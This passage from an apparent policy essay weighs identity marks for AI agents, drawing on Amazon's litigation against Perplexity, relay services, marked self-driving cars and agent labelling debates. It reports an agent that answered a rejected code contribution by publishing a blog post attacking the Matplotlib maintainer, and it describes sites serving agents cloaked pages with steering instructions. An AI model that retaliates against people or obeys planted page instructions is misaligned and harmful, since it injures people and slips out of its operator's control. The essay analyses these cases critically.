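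Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Judge Milan Smith had written in August that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

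The ruling does not give agents a right of access. The court limited it to one kind of law and to the way Comet works, so the outcome could differ for an agent that contacts Amazon from its provider's servers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court also left other claims open. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users. That could shift the risk from Perplexity to its customers, because the customers agreed to Amazon's terms.

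Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, seemed to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had already said that Muse could not see people's passwords or payment methods.

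Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a reasonable argument for identification, but an agent's provider might avoid identifying it because a marked agent is easy to refuse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. OpenAI's agent was already signing its web requests at the end of 2025, so a verifiable identity would not be enough to give it access.

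Comet and Muse show that a site can exclude an agent that has no mark. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* showed that a mark can also lead sites to refuse an agent, although most of the sites that refused an imitation of Claude-User accepted the real one. A mark that nobody can verify may therefore be the worst choice for an honest agent, because it draws refusals from sites that block impostors as well as from sites that block agents.

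Some sites would rather charge AI agents than block them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets publishers charge AI crawlers to read a page. A publisher can bill only the visitors it can identify, so agents that hide can avoid paying. If Ruth's provider identifies its agent and passes on the charge, she pays a fee that users of hidden agents can avoid.

Exclusion is most serious for people who can't easily do without an agent. If Amazon blocks a sighted customer's agent, they can shop by hand, but a blind customer may be using an agent because a shop's buttons have no labels that a screen reader can read aloud. A site that blocks all agents treats both customers the same, and an exception for disabled customers would require them to disclose a disability to shop there. Anonymous credentials could avoid this by letting the site limit visitors without learning who they are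 or why they use an agent.

Disabled people don't necessarily object to being identified. In a 2014 survey by WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, more than three quarters of screen-reader users were comfortable with letting websites detect their software. However, few sites had any reason to refuse screen readers.

Telephone relay services are a closer precedent. In the United States, a deaf person can type to an operator, who reads the words aloud to a business and types back the reply. The operator announces the relay service at the start of the call, which works like a persistent mark. Some people hang up because they mistake the operator for a telemarketer, and the Federal Communications Commission has asked the public not to hang up. American disability rules require businesses that serve the public to respond to relay calls as they do to other calls.

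A man who has lost his speech and has an AI agent telephone for him may be treated the same way as a relay caller. No rule seems to require a business to treat his agent's call like any other, though general disability law may sometimes help him. The relay rule shows that a legislature can keep the mark without accepting the exclusion, by restricting what a business may do in response to the announcement.

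### Hostility

In October 2016 Volvo was preparing to test self-driving cars with ordinary families in London. Erik Coelingh, one of its senior engineers, told *The Observer* that the cars would be unmarked. Coelingh expected other drivers to challenge marked cars by braking hard in front of them or getting in their way, but acknowledged that it would be scientifically interesting to mark some of the cars and compare. Volvo later scaled back its trials and did not provide that comparison.

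Later research suggests that drivers respond differently to a car they know is automated. In a small field experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2020), people drove behind an automated car. When they could recognise it as automated, those who trusted the technology followed more closely, those who distrusted it kept a greater distance, and others drove as usual. Following too closely can be dangerous without being hostile, and keeping a greater distance may make a road safer.

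Even so, most people want to know when a vehicle is driving itself. In a British survey of about 4,800 people by Jack Stilgoe's research team at University College London, 87 per cent thought this must be clear to other road users. Only 44 per cent of the specialists who answered the same question agreed.

Mercedes-Benz chose the opposite approach from Volvo. In December 2023 it announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise exterior lights that show when its cars' automated system is driving. Turquoise is easy to see and hard to confuse with a brake light or an indicator. Police can also see from the lights that the person behind the wheel may be allowed to look away from the road. The lights go out when the driver switches the system off, so they indicate what is currently in control rather than what kind of car it is.

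The most serious attacks have involved machines that anyone could recognise. In Chandler, Arizona, police recorded 21 incidents involving Waymo's test vehicles over about two years to late 2018. People threw stones at the vehicles and slashed a tyre, and one man pointed a gun at a safety driver. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco smashed the windows of an empty Waymo robotaxi, and somebody threw in a firework that set it alight. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. People have also kicked delivery robots, tipped them over and stolen food from them.

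A lamp or a label would hardly have changed these attacks, because the machines give themselves away.

| Machine | What gives it away without a mark | What a mark adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Roof sensors and an empty driver's seat | Almost nothing |
| Delivery robot | Its shape | Almost nothing |
| Private car in automated mode | Very little | Other drivers know that a person may not be watching the road |
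| Agent on the telephone | Its rhythm and tone, to some listeners | Every listener knows |
| Agent on a website | Its typing and mouse movements, to sites that analyse them | Every site knows |

An agent like Ruth's is more like a private car than a robotaxi, so Volvo's worry is more relevant to it than the burned taxis are. A phone call can't be physically attacked, so hostility to a software agent usually means insults, time-wasting or a hang-up. An insult may hurt nobody if no person hears it, but Ruth still doesn't get her table if the receptionist hangs up.

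Physical hostility can easily endanger people. The gunman in Arizona threatened a person, and a burning car endangers everyone nearby. In San Francisco in 2024, two men kept a robotaxi from moving by standing in front of it and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, who had no driver to help her. Drone broadcasts create a similar danger by leading an angry stranger to the operator. A mark that reveals only that an agent is an AI is much safer in this respect than one that reveals the principal's location.

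### Pages written for agents

A website that recognises an agent can show it a page that human customers never see. This can be helpful, because a plain list of seats and prices is easier for software to read than an animated seating plan, and *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that sites serve agents separately. But a dishonest shop could show agents higher prices, invented reviews or text designed to steer them, while showing everyone else an ordinary page. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that some sites already publish instructions intended to influence AI models.

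If the agent pays too much, Ruth bears the loss, because the agent can't suffer from it. She may never find out, since the page looks normal when she opens it herself. An honest competing theatre can also lose out if false information leads thousands of agents to avoid it.

A mark makes this deception easier, since the site only has to read a line of text. Leaving out the mark gives limited protection because, as Wang and colleagues showed, a determined site can recognise undeclared agents from the way they use a page. But a mark that names the provider also lets an attacker prepare a different page for each provider's model.

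The best defence is to compare what different visitors see. A provider could open a sample of pages once under its own name and once as an ordinary browser, then investigate sites where the price or the facts differ. The draft Stealth Bot Prohibition Act might prohibit these tests, because it bans disguising bots as human users. A legislature that requires agents to identify themselves could exempt such tests, or let a consumer authority carry them out.

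### The agent that attacked a maintainer

People also suffer when agents carry no traceable identity. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, free software that scientists and engineers use to draw charts. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then searched for information about him and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice against AI, and speculated about his motives.

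Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun was an AI, but not who was running it. The agent's own website disclosed that it was an AI, and Shambaugh cited the disclosure when he closed the submission. He publicly asked the operator to come forward. Somebody eventually did, but anonymously, and denied telling the agent to write the attack or reading it before publication. Without a name, Shambaugh could not check that account or hold anyone responsible.

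The case supports both sides of the argument. The agent's disclosure led to its exclusion, as opponents of labels would predict, and the label did not protect Shambaugh from what followed. A registered pseudonym would have been more useful to him, since a court or the hosting platform could have traced it to the operator. But the agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that people can install on their own computers, so an operator could have avoided registration.

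The attack also shows why there needs to be a way to complain when someone refuses to deal with an agent. Shambaugh had an ordinary reason for keeping the task for beginners, since they learn by doing it. If he had been unfair, the agent's principal could have argued with him under a real name or pseudonym, and he would have had someone to reply to.

### Suspicion of people who are not bots

Labels on agents could also help people who are mistaken for machines. Jakesch and colleagues (2019) found that participants trusted Airbnb hosts about equally whether they believed the hosts had written all the profiles or AI had. When participants believed the profiles were a mixture but didn't know which were which, they distrusted hosts whose profiles seemed artificial to them, so a person who writes stiffly can lose a booking.

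Reliable labels would remove some of that suspicion. Suppose a planning application receives 1,000 comments, 100 of them from different agents. With no labels, one comment in ten comes from an agent. If 90 of the agents carry labels, only 10 of the remaining 910 comments come from agents, or about one in 90, so an official has little reason to doubt any particular resident. If only 30 agents carry labels, the share is still 70 in 970, or about one in 14.

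The benefit therefore depends on how many agents comply. High compliance could also create a risk, because once people assume that unlabelled messages come from humans, the few unlabelled agents become more convincing. The counsellors on the Indian crisis helpline would still gain from high compliance, because fewer clients would have reason to ask whether they were talking to a human.

### Dismissed unread

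A label can shut an agent out without any open refusal or insult if people stop reading when they see it. A post on astral100, a blog written in the voice of an AI agent that helped to draft a disclosure standard, makes this argument against compulsory labels. One of the standard's required fields states that the account is an AI. According to the post, such a label lets readers decide how much a message matters before reading it, and some social media users block labelled accounts on sight or have software hide them.

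astral100 argues that spam is a problem of behaviour. A person who replies to every conversation is as tiresome as an agent that does the same, yet the person gets muted and the agent gets a compulsory label. The post compares this to making people from a distrusted group announce their membership before they can take part, while accepting that the stakes and history are very different. It also distinguishes between making a fact available in a profile and having to display it next to one's name.

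The comparison with people is the weakest part of the argument. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues state that discrimination against human groups is a serious problem and discrimination against machines is not. The argument is stronger when it concerns the person behind the agent. If somebody who writes poorly in English has an agent present a sound objection to a new road, an official who skips comments labelled as coming from agents ignores that person. The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues suggests that people may not make allowances for the human behind an agent even when they know there is one.

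The usual reply is that people are entitled to choose whom they deal with, and can't do so without knowing which accounts are agents. They have no obligation to give a stranger's software their attention. An agent can produce a thousand comments in the time it takes an official to read one, so a rule that every message deserves a reading would favour whoever sends the most. Muting an account after it has misbehaved doesn't solve this problem, because its operator can easily open another.

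Knowing more about a speaker can also help people make better judgements. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot changed people's views less when a notice disclosed that its purpose was to persuade them. That is a disadvantage for whoever deployed the chatbot, but the readers' reaction seems sensible. The customers' reaction in *Machines vs. Humans* is harder to defend, because they judged a caller less favourably even though it had proved as competent as good human workers.

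Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues consider whether people might agree not to be told when they are dealing with a machine. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen so that a musician's sex doesn't influence the jury, and people might likewise accept unlabelled machines if that improved cooperation. But asking someone's permission for a machine to pass as human would reveal that it is a machine, so people would have to approve a general policy in advance. They could reasonably approve it for opponents in a game but reject it for callers who want their money.

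The right to refuse to deal with an agent also depends on who is refusing. A reader may ignore every labelled account without giving a reason, and a restaurant may prefer to speak to its guests directly. A benefits office has less freedom to hang up on a claimant's agent, because it owes the claimant a decision and the claimant can't go to another office.
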